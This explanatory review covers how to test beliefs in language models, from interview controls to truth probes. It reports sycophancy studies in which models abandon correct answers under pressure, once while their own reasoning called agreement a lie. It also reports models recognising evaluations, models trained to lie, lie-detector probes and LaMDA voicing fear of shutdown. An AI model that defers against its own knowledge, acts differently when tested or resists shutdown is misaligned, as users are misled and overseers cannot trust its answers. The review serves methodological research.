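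The comparison with people was not quite equal. The models received a written record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember the rounds and choose within three seconds.

Renaming the moves in rock-paper-scissors as letters removes habits attached to the word "rock", but the prompt still has to explain which letter beats which. A model could recognise the game from that circular pattern, and it may have read about staying one step ahead of an opponent. GPT-5 could also have been finding patterns in the program's moves without attributing expectations to the program.

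An experiment could test this by adding an opponent with an equally complicated pattern unrelated to expectations, such as a rule based on the round number. If GPT-5 exploited that pattern just as well, its success against level 2 would be weaker evidence of reasoning about another player.

### Leaving out the instructions

A model can infer what kind of task it faces from the wording of the instructions. In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) tried to avoid this by adapting nine laboratory tests for rats and mice, including mazes and levers, without describing any of the tasks to the model. The model sees a map made of text characters, receives a numerical reward, and has to discover the goal by trial and error. The tests measure learning and memory, but the same design could be used to test belief.

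Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with 38.0% for random moves and a rough estimate of 78.9% for rodents. But the models' scores use the best of three map formats for each task. With only the standard format, they drop by about 5 to 15 points, which could put Claude below the rodents.

The design also gives the model more help than "reward only" suggests. The prompt says that the model is in a behavioural experiment and advises it to repeat rewarded actions, keep track of its position and test hypotheses. One small model's score fell from 46.7% to 35.6% with a minimal prompt, although there were only 15 trials per task. In the water maze, where a real mouse has to find a hidden platform, the map shows the platform as a symbol, so a simple program that heads for any visible goal finds it every time.

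The tasks come from published experiments, so leaving out the instructions doesn't make the tasks new. A model that can identify a T-shaped maze may already have learned what researchers usually reward there.

### How to argue that a test is new

A designer should say exactly which part of the test is new, because a model may have learned the rest:

| What is new | How to support the claim | What the model may still have learned |
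|---|---|---|
| The wording | Write the items after the model's training and keep them private | The same story in other words |
| The names of objects or moves | Use arbitrary letters | The structure of the task |
| A fact that determines the answer | Draw it at random in each run and let the model discover it | The rule that leads from the fact to the answer |
| The whole task | Search the training data, if the developer has published it | A similar task that the search missed |

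The argument in the third row is the strongest because it doesn't depend on knowing what the model has read. The two screen stories in each pair have the same text but follow opposite discoveries. A model that guessed would get ten pairs right about once in a million attempts, and a model that had memorised an answer to each story would never do so. But even a thousand correct pairs would not show that the rule about blocked views was new to the model.

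The designer can make that rule cover more cases by varying what prevents Sally from knowing. It might be a screen in one run, and a sound she can't hear or a note in a code she can't read in another, with the model having to discover each limitation for itself. The questions could also vary, from where Sally will look to what she will ask Anne. A single rule that covered every combination would come close to meeting Whiten's criterion, even if the model had learned it from text, although the model could instead have learned a separate rule for each combination.

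## Take the questioner's influence out of a conversation

*Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) is an interview that Blake Lemoine and a colleague at Google conducted with LaMDA, the company's system for generating chatbots. Lemoine was a software engineer whose job was to test LaMDA for bias. He had come to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had experiences of its own, and he wanted to persuade others at Google. Like von Osten, he asked the questions himself, had an answer in mind, and saw each reply before asking the next question.

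Early in the interview, he tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient. He asks whether this is true, and LaMDA answers "Absolutely". The question presupposes that LaMDA is sentient, so even a "no" would not have denied it. He then asks what they could discuss to "show off your version of sentience", and later says the purpose of the conversation is "to convince more engineers that you are a person". His colleague compares LaMDA to Johnny 5, a film robot that struggles to convince people it is sentient.

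The published text combines nine conversations, four of them Lemoine's and five his colleague's. Lemoine says in the original memo that he and his colleague shortened the material, reordered some exchanges and reworded some of their own questions, but kept LaMDA's replies verbatim. They marked the reworded questions as edited, including the one about people at Google, so the published version doesn't show exactly what LaMDA was answering. The changed order matters too, because a model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation. When asked an open question about its fears, LaMDA said it feared being turned off, but readers can't tell from the edited interview what came before that question, though the memo linked to the full transcripts.

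The interview lacks a comparison with the same interview under the opposite presupposition. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers, 2023) describes a small step in this direction. Reed Berkowitz added the word "not" to Lemoine's question and asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, whether it wanted more people at Google to know that it was *not* sentient. The answers from different runs included "That's correct" and "Yes, I'm not sentient", but also "Well, I am sentient". Chalmers concludes that such fragile reports are not compelling evidence of consciousness.

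However, GPT-3 and LaMDA were different systems. In Mind Matters News' *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?* (2024), Lemoine says that a language model was only one of LaMDA's many components, and that GPT-3 could not stay consistent within a single conversation. His host had asked GPT-3 twice whether it was sentient and got a yes and then a no, so chance may explain some of the variation in Berkowitz's answers. A proper comparison would have run both versions of the whole interview on LaMDA many times.

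### Lemoine's defence

Lemoine agrees that leading questions would be a problem but denies that he asked any. He told Ruggiero (2023), in *How Do We Meet the AI Moment?*, that his questions were open-ended and that he followed LaMDA's lead. He also says he knew he might be seeing what he wanted to see, so he spent months trying to prove himself wrong. He tried to show that LaMDA was only playacting, that it had no coherent personality and that it could not reason in complex ways. By his account, every attempt failed. His belief also began before the published interview. According to Michigan Public (2022), he had been asking LaMDA about religious topics when it wrote that it had a soul.

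Many of his questions are open, and some are sceptical. He asks LaMDA whether he might just be projecting, and why it talks about having been in a classroom when it can't have been. But an open question is no longer neutral once an earlier message has stated the conversation's purpose. His attempts to prove himself wrong might be better evidence, but the interview doesn't report them in enough detail to judge.

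Tiku (2022) reports in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that Lemoine concluded, in his capacity as a priest, that LaMDA was a person, and then tried to conduct experiments to prove it. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, so it had thought she wanted a robot. He may well have been right, but the same explanation fits his own interview, in which he treated LaMDA as a person and it replied that it was one.

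He had already made the right kind of comparison when he tested LaMDA for bias. He had it continue a story about a man applying for a bank loan, then changed one detail, such as the man's age, and checked whether the events at the bank changed too. A mirrored interview changes the questioner's assumption in the same way and compares the answers.

### Rephrasing until the answer is right

A questioner who knows the answer can also steer a model by deciding when to ask again and when to stop. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, made this argument about planning, the task of finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They think many reports of planning by language models actually describe people correcting the plans through repeated prompts, a method they call notorious for the Clever Hans effect. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*,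 adds that the person may steer the model without meaning to. The model only has to keep guessing while someone who can recognise a correct plan keeps prompting.

For any such conversation, Kambhampati asks whether a person or a program writes the follow-up prompts, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add information about the problem or merely urge the model to try again.

The third question matters even when no person takes part. In Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle, GPT-4 solved 34% of problems at the first attempt after seeing one example. When a program checked each plan and sent back criticism, the success rate reached 82% within 15 rounds. If every attempt had an independent 34% chance of success, 15 guesses would solve 99.8% of the problems (1 − 0.66¹⁵). Real attempts aren't independent, because some problems are harder than others, but a rise to 82% still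 needn't mean that the model learned anything from the criticism. Replacing the criticism with "try again" would show how much the criticism contributed. GPT-4 is an old model, but a questioner can steer a better planner in the same way.

In an experiment on belief, the steering can look quite harmless. The experimenter asks where Sally will look, the model says the couch, and the experimenter suggests thinking about it again. Suppose a model guesses between two places and changes its answer half the time when someone says this:

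| Whom the experimenter asks to think again | First answers correct | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only models that answered wrongly | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Every model | 50% | 50% | 50% |

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, from progressive sycophancy, in which it gives up a wrong one. An experimenter who challenges only wrong answers will never see the regressive kind and can easily mistake the progressive kind for reasoning.

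### Following the user's view

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards the view the user appears to hold. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, measured how long models resist it. They took 100 questions that contain a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. Another language model played a user who was sure of the assumption and kept disputing the correct answer, for up to 25 turns. The model under test had given in once it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice:

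| Model | Gave in within 5 turns | Gave in within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include the 2 to 8% of questions on which the model did not state the correct position even in its first reply. Models gave in less often when the user's assumption was a stereotype about a group of people, at rates of 20% to 62% within 25 turns.

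Each conversation ended as soon as the model gave in, so the long conversations illustrate selective stopping well. A model with only a 4% chance of giving in at each turn would give in during 64% of 25-turn conversations, which is close to the result for GPT-5.6 Terra. An interviewer who hopes for a particular statement and stops on hearing it will therefore usually get it, even from a model that rejects it at nearly every turn.

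When a model gave in, its reasoning still contained the correct answer in 50 to 89% of the cases Tang and colleagues analysed, among the models whose reasoning they could read. DeepSeek's reasoning about the traffic lights described agreeing with the user as a lie, but the model agreed anyway. A statement made late in an argument is therefore poor evidence of what the model would say without the argument.

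Asking for the model's view before the user expresses one makes it easier to tell whether the model is deferring to the user or was uncertain all along. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) asks for the model's view in the first round and has the user disagree in the second.

The tone of a conversation may matter as well. The models' positions weakened after 44% of the simulated user's emotional appeals, but after 22% of its plain disagreements. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so the difference may partly reflect when it made those appeals. Lemoine was often warm in his interview with LaMDA, and promised to do everything he could to make sure that others treated it well.

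Scorers should not count every sympathetic reply as deference. *FIGS* (2026) criticises earlier measurements for failing to distinguish acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. "I can see why that worries you" acknowledges the concern without endorsing the claim.

### Mirrored conversations on a large scale

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested 13 models on 38 claims (for example, that euthanasia should be legal). For each claim, each model had separate conversations in Brazilian Portuguese with a simulated user who agreed with it, one who disagreed and one who was undecided. The user asked for the model's opinion in half of the conversations and debated the claim without ever asking in the other half. After five turns, a judge model decided which side the tested model had taken.

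A model counted as sycophantic on a claim if it sided with the supporter in one conversation and with the opponent in the other. The median model was sycophantic on 50% of claims when users asked for its opinion and on 79% when they only argued. In the debates, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 8%, and Llama 4 Maverick the highest, at 95%. When users asked directly, the models overwhelmingly held to scientific facts, such as that the Earth is round.

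Each of these conversations took place only once, so some of the apparent sycophancy could be luck. A model that chose sides at random would agree with both users on a quarter of the claims, but it would also oppose both users on another quarter. Twelve of the 13 models opposed both users on at most about 5% of claims, so luck can't explain much of the result. The exception, Haiku, opposed both users on 21% of claims in the debates, so its answers depended on the user more often than its sycophancy rate of 8% suggests.

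It is harder to tell whether the models were responding to the users' opinions or to their arguments. The supporter and the opponent gave different arguments as well as different opinions, so a model persuaded by both sets of arguments would count as sycophantic. Measuring deference to the user's opinion alone would require simulated users who state their views without giving reasons.

### Recognising the test

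A model can also give the answer an experiment seems to call for, even if the questioner has expressed no view. This is the problem of demand characteristics, which the psychologist Martin Orne described in people in 1962. Acquaintances he asked to do five push-ups as a favour tended to ask "Why?", while others he asked to do them as part of an experiment tended to ask "Where?" People who volunteer for a study usually want it to succeed, so they look for hints about its purpose and try to behave accordingly.

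In 2024, Aadesh Salecha and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. They gave models a standard personality questionnaire and varied how many of its questions appeared in one prompt. Including more questions made it easier to infer that this was a personality test, and the models described themselves as more extraverted and less neurotic. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.2 human standard deviations, enough to take an average person past about 88% of other people. Reversing the wording of the questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, so a habit of agreeing with statements explains only part of it.

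Models can often recognise a test even when it contains no questionnaire. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This measures what a model can detect when asked, which may be more than it takes into account otherwise.

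Recognising a test matters less when the test has a correct answer. A model that knows it is taking a false-belief task still has to work out where Sally will look, unless it also recognises the story. But the question of whether a model fears being turned off has no agreed answer, so the model's reply can more easily reflect what the experimenter seems to want.

Orne's remedy was to describe an experiment to people who had not taken part and ask how they would behave in it. If they could produce the expected results from the description alone, the real subjects might have done so too. An experimenter testing a language model can show the questions to 100 fresh copies and ask each what the study is meant to find. If most of them name the hypothesis, the questions need rewriting. If rewriting doesn't help, the experimenter can at least ask each question in a separate conversation, so that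 no copy sees the whole questionnaire.

### Letting a program ask the questions

Blinding is easiest with a fixed script, because its questions can't change in response to the replies. But a fixed script also can't follow up on a vague reply, so many researchers have another language model conduct the interview.

The choice of interviewer can change the result considerably. Tang and colleagues had different simulated users put the same 100 questions to DeepSeek V4 Pro:

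| Who argued with the model | Gave in within 5 turns | Gave in within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | 20% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with four tactics | 33% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with all 24 tactics | 46% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with all 24 tactics | 50% | 92% |

These interviewers had instructions to defend a false belief, so leading the model was part of their task. The study doesn't show that an interviewer with neutral instructions would lead the model too. But an instruction such as "find out whether this model has feelings" already names the result that would count as a discovery, and the interviewer may well write questions that presuppose that result.

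Nogueira and colleagues told their interviewer how the benchmark worked and which side to take. That suits an experiment on pressure, but an interviewer meant to be neutral should be given only the topic and the rules for asking questions. Tang and colleagues told their interviewer less, withholding the judge's scores and the other model's reasoning.

An experimenter can check for leading questions by showing readers only the interviewer's side of the transcripts. If most readers can tell which answer the interviewer was hoping for, the model could have too. The test works equally well for human interviewers, and Lemoine's side of the LaMDA interview would clearly fail it.

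### A protocol for interviews

1. Write the questions and the permitted follow-ups in advance. Follow-ups such as "Can you give an example?" should fit any answer.
2. Ask a neutral version of each question in a fresh conversation, to record the model's answer before anyone has expressed a view.
3. Prepare two mirrored versions that differ only in what they presuppose, and run both equally often in separate conversations.
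4. Decide how many turns and conversations there will be, and complete them all whatever the model says. If the questioner challenges any answers, challenge all of them.
5. Use a questioner who doesn't know the answer. In a false-belief task, the questioner can receive the story without the sentence that says whether Sally watched. If the question is about the model's own beliefs, nobody knows the answer, so keep the hypothesis and the results of earlier conversations from the questioner.
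6. Score the first answer and the last answer separately.
7. Publish every transcript in its original order and wording, including the conversations that led nowhere. An edited version can accompany them but not replace them.

### A mirrored interview with numbers

Suppose an experimenter has 50 claims about a model's own likes and dislikes. One is that it enjoys writing poetry. In one conversation the questioner says "I assume that you enjoy writing poetry. Is that right?" and in another "I assume that you don't enjoy writing poetry. Is that right?" These are invented results:

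| | Agrees that it doesn't | Disagrees that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees that it does** | 33 claims | 11 claims |
| **Disagrees that it does** | 4 claims | 2 claims |

An experimenter who used only the first version would report that the model confirmed 44 of the 50 claims, or 88%. But the model also agreed with the opposite of 37 claims, or 74%. It took the same position in both conversations on only 15 claims, accepting 11 and rejecting 4.

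Even someone who knows only the two totals can detect the problem. A model that always took the same position would agree with one version of each claim and reject the other, so its two rates of agreement would add up to 100%. Any excess is the share of claims on which it agreed with both versions minus the share on which it agreed with neither:

88% + 74% − 100% = 66% − 4% = 62%

The model must therefore have agreed with both versions of at least 62% of the claims.

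Agreeing with both versions looks like deference, but a model that simply tends to say "yes" would do the same. To distinguish these explanations, the questioner can state a view and then ask a question that may point the other way:

| Questioner's view | Question | Defers to the questioner | Always says yes | Consistently reports enjoying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You enjoy poetry | Do you enjoy it? | yes | yes | yes |
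| You enjoy poetry | Do you dislike it? | no | yes | no |
| You dislike poetry | Do you enjoy it? | no | yes | yes |
| You dislike poetry | Do you dislike it? | yes | yes | no |

The model should also state its position in a full sentence, because "no" is an ambiguous reply to "You don't enjoy it, is that right?" Each version needs several runs to separate the effect of the questioner's assumption from randomness.

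Mirrored questions can remove the questioner's influence from a model's answer, but not the influence of its training text. A model that reports enjoying poetry whatever the questioner assumes has passed this test, but it may have learned the report from people who wrote about enjoying poetry. Chalmers raises the same difficulty about LaMDA, whose training text contained much discussion of consciousness.

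## Check that a reading of internal activations follows truth and not a cue

Some researchers try to avoid the problems of interviews by looking for a model's beliefs in its activations instead of its answers. Their usual tool is a linear probe, which they train like this:

1. Collect statements that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "The city of Paris is in France".
2. Run each statement through the model and save the activations at its last word or full stop, from one of the model's layers (its successive stages of processing). By that point the model has processed the whole statement.
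3. Find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. A standard formula turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1.
4. Test the probe on statements that played no part in the training.

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers often speak of a "truth direction".

A probe trained to read truth from a model's activations can learn a cue instead, even though the model has no questioner to please and the probe never receives the text. The activations contain information about the text's grammar, its topic and how predictable its words are, and training gives weight to anything that separates the true examples from the false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by detecting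 grass or sand. They list properties that could be mistaken for truth in a typical training set, including "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks".

### A search without labels

People have to supply the labels "true" and "false", and they can be wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

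1. Write each question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Save the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that the answer word itself no longer separates them.
4. Train a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, *p*₊ for "yes" and *p*₋ for "no", and makes this loss as small as possible:

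loss = [*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + [the smaller of *p*₊ and *p*₋]²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging:

| *p*₊ | *p*₋ | Inconsistency | Hedging | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

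The last two rows have the same loss, so training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result, so its accuracy could never fall below 50%.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. The researchers also tested a misleading cue by putting a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. In one model, UnifiedQA, the cue lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not mislead the probe, whose accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

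### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can bring this loss to zero by tracking any property that divides the questions into two groups. Suppose half the questions end with the word "Shed" and the other half with "Banana". A probe could give *p*₊ = 1 and *p*₋ = 0 to every "Shed" question, and the reverse to every "Banana" question. The two probabilities add up to 1 and neither is hedged, so the loss is zero whatever the right answers are.

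The proof shows only that such a probe is possible, so the researchers tested whether training would produce one. They trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the random word perfectly instead.

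A more realistic version of the experiment added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to the prompt at random. The probes recovered Alice's opinion rather than the reviewer's. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer, not a representation of her belief. Another of their experiments avoids this problem because the prompt doesn't give Alice's answer to the final question. In it, Alice sorts texts by topic and always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes still predicted the wrong answer she would have given about companies, while doing well on other topics.

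Burns suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could check each one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, since a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a change to the normalisation in step 3, meant to make the probe less likely to follow other prominent features instead of truth. That could help with random words, but it may not help with a character's beliefs, because they are as consistent as the model's own.

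Probes trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. A random word can't mislead such a probe because it doesn't correlate with the labels, but a cue that does correlate with them still can.

### Statements with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes trained with labels, following a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that uses small neural networks instead of linear probes. They trained the probes on several topics and tested them on another, then added "not" to the test statements. These are the results for the last layer of LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta:

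| Test statements | Original | Negated | Negated, after training on negations from another topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

A probe that ignored "not" would give a statement and its negation the same reading, so it would score only about 17% on the negated facts. The actual score of 40.8% suggests that the probe doesn't simply ignore "not", but a probe for truth would clearly score higher.

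The method of Burns and colleagues did no better on pairs of simple statements and their negations, where its accuracy was 50 to 57%. In the last layer, its average reading was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. It had mostly learned to detect "not", which the normalisation was supposed to prevent.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, replied with simpler, less ambiguous statements and a possible explanation. The close association between "Paris" and "France" goes with truth in "Paris is in France" but with falsehood in "Paris is not in France". The correlation between truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. Training a probe on both kinds together therefore makes it much harder for the probe to succeed by measuring how likely the text is.

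Results also depend on which layer is probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on positive statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed. In layers 4 to 10 of 32, the probes scored close to 1 on positive statements and close to 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, they scored well on both. This layer effect can't fully explain the result of Levinstein and Herrmann, who probed the last few layers, though of an older model.

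### Facts implanted by further training

An experimenter can only guess whether a model believes most statements. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant beliefs and then measured how deeply the model held them. For example, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, from a world where cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. They did the same for 23 other false facts, and compared this method with stating the fact in the prompt and with directly editing the model's parameters.

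They measured whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether the fact looked true to a linear probe. A cue could affect each of these measures:

| Measure | Example | How a cue could produce the result | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in related tasks | Write code for a smart oven | A training document resembled the task, or the model mentions 450°F whenever it can | Remove similar documents; add tasks where the fact is irrelevant |
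| Survival under challenge | Tell the model that it has just been trained on something false | The model gives in to please the challenger, or holds out by repeating its training text | Challenge facts it learned in the ordinary way |
| Resemblance to true statements | Apply a probe trained on general knowledge | The probe responds to the style of the documents or to what the prompt asserts | Implant true facts by the same method |

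Training on documents did well on all three measures when the false fact was plausible, but less well when the false fact contradicted basic knowledge, as does the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A fact stated in the prompt also affected related tasks, and the probe usually classified it as true, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. A high probe reading therefore didn't guarantee that the belief would last. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts from a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned the facts in longer arguments.

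Slocum and colleagues then made the probe's task harder. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, and trained a probe to separate true from false across these and 20 facts they had not implanted. A probe that detected only whether a fact came from artificial documents would have misclassified the implanted true facts. The probe identified most of the false facts, but missed all the false facts about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events.

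Even when a probe detects an implanted fact, the model may still believe that fact. The researchers found that their probe responded partly to how normal a text seemed, and their artificial documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

### Make truth and the cue disagree

The first control is to build training and test sets in which truth and the suspected cue point in opposite directions, as in half of the four-cell design. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this for earlier probes. They had models answer questions both as a helpful assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones, but the instructions at the start of the prompt were enough to do that, since the assistant was always right and the character always wrong. The researchers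 therefore placed both answers after the character's instructions. They also built three more test sets:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the wrong answer is the more probable one.
- **Character's belief:** the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance:** the model must give 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong one is "[11]", which follows it.

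One of the probes comes from Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*. It reads the activations while the model answers that question about its previous reply. These are some of the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Both answers after the character's instructions | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
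| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Scores near zero for compliance mean that the probes almost always ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training examples include orders to give the wrong answer, so that the right answer and the obedient one differ. Its perfect scores on the three extra sets are unsurprising because the researchers designed the training to remove those cues, so the 0.98 is better evidence.

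This control works only for cues that somebody has thought of. In another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three extra sets, but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instructions. The probe was probably following another cue that nobody has identified.

A cue can also make a model seem to have lost track of the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret digit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true digit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be following either. When tested on conversations with a rival, the probe scored 0.006 for truth and therefore 0.994 for the required answer.

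A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the 0.006 does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe. The probe that scored 1.000 also had about twice as many training examples, so separating truth from the required answer may not account for the whole improvement. And because the prompt stated the digit, this probe may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt, which would be weaker evidence of belief than the perfect score suggests.

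### Assign labels at random

A probe can also succeed by memorising its examples. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per word at each layer, so a probe trained on fewer statements than that can usually fit any set of labels. Testing on new statements helps, but not if they reuse cities the probe has memorised.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a baseline for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Applied to cities, it means giving each city a random label, keeping that label in every statement about the city, and training a second probe on these labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

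selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

In one task in *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on the real labels were right at least 99.97% of the time, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of chance. Memorisation can't explain a gap that large. A smaller gap is harder to interpret, because *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe.

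High selectivity doesn't rule out a cue, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with the cue as well as with truth. The remedy is to shuffle them only among statements that share the cue. Suppose that 80% of the statements about European cities are true, but only 20% of an equal number about Asian cities. A probe that recognises only the continent will be right 80% of the time:

| Probe | Accuracy | Lead over labels shuffled freely (50%) | Lead over labels shuffled within continents (80%) |
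|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises only the continent | 80% | 30 points | 0 points |
| Also responds to truth | 95% | 45 points | 15 points |

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this stricter shuffle. The researchers suspected that the cue was the model's position in its reasoning, so they shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still outperformed those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for another. Like the first control, this one requires the experimenter to identify the cue beforehand.

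### Move to new topics and forms

A transfer test can expose a cue that nobody has identified, if the cue is missing or reversed in the new material. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers. They did equally badly when the prompt asked for a dishonest speaker, which made false statements the expected ones.

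A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on all of them, so a failure to transfer doesn't prove that a model has no general representation of truth. Some cues transfer too, so successful transfer doesn't show that a probe follows truth. For example, commonly believed statements tend to be true in geography, chemistry and history. To test for this cue, the experimenter needs true statements that most people reject and false ones that most people accept.

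Lies that a model learned in training are harder to detect than lies it tells on instruction. Cooney tested four detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse than they did on instructed lies. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 82% (averaged over lies and honest answers). But Cooney had used the same written reasoning to verify what the models believed, which favoured that judge. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

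### Change the activation and watch the behaviour

A probe can extract accurate information that the model itself never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The nephew can forecast prices perfectly by reversing his uncle's tips, but these forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle doesn't act on them. To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, the experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes.

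Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada, followed by "This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which made the claim true, and saved the activations. Then they ran the Chicago prompt again, replaced one set of activations at a time with the matching set from the Toronto run, and measured the change in the log-odds of "TRUE" over "FALSE".

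Replacing activations had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and just before the answer. Replacements at the name probably changed which city the model was processing, and those just before the answer changed the word it was about to produce. Only the activations at the end of the statement are good candidates for a representation of truth. A change in behaviour after a replacement therefore shows that the activation affects the output, but not what it represents.

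A more specific test is to push the activations along the direction a probe has found and see whether the model's answers change. Ying and colleagues did this in Llama-8B with 1,024 factual questions. Directions found using a single kind of truth raised the log-odds of the right answer over a wrong one by an average of 0.05, enough to move a probability of 50% to 51.2%. The general direction, which predicted truth across all the kinds, lowered the log-odds by 0.07. This direction may be useful for monitoring a model but play no part in how the model answers.

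Ying and colleagues found several directions at right angles to each other that all predicted truth, so a model with one direction removed may still use another. *Refit the Probe* therefore argues that removing a single direction can't show whether a model needs the information. An experimenter can train a new probe after the removal, and if the new probe still predicts truth, unchanged behaviour is weak evidence about whether the model uses truth.

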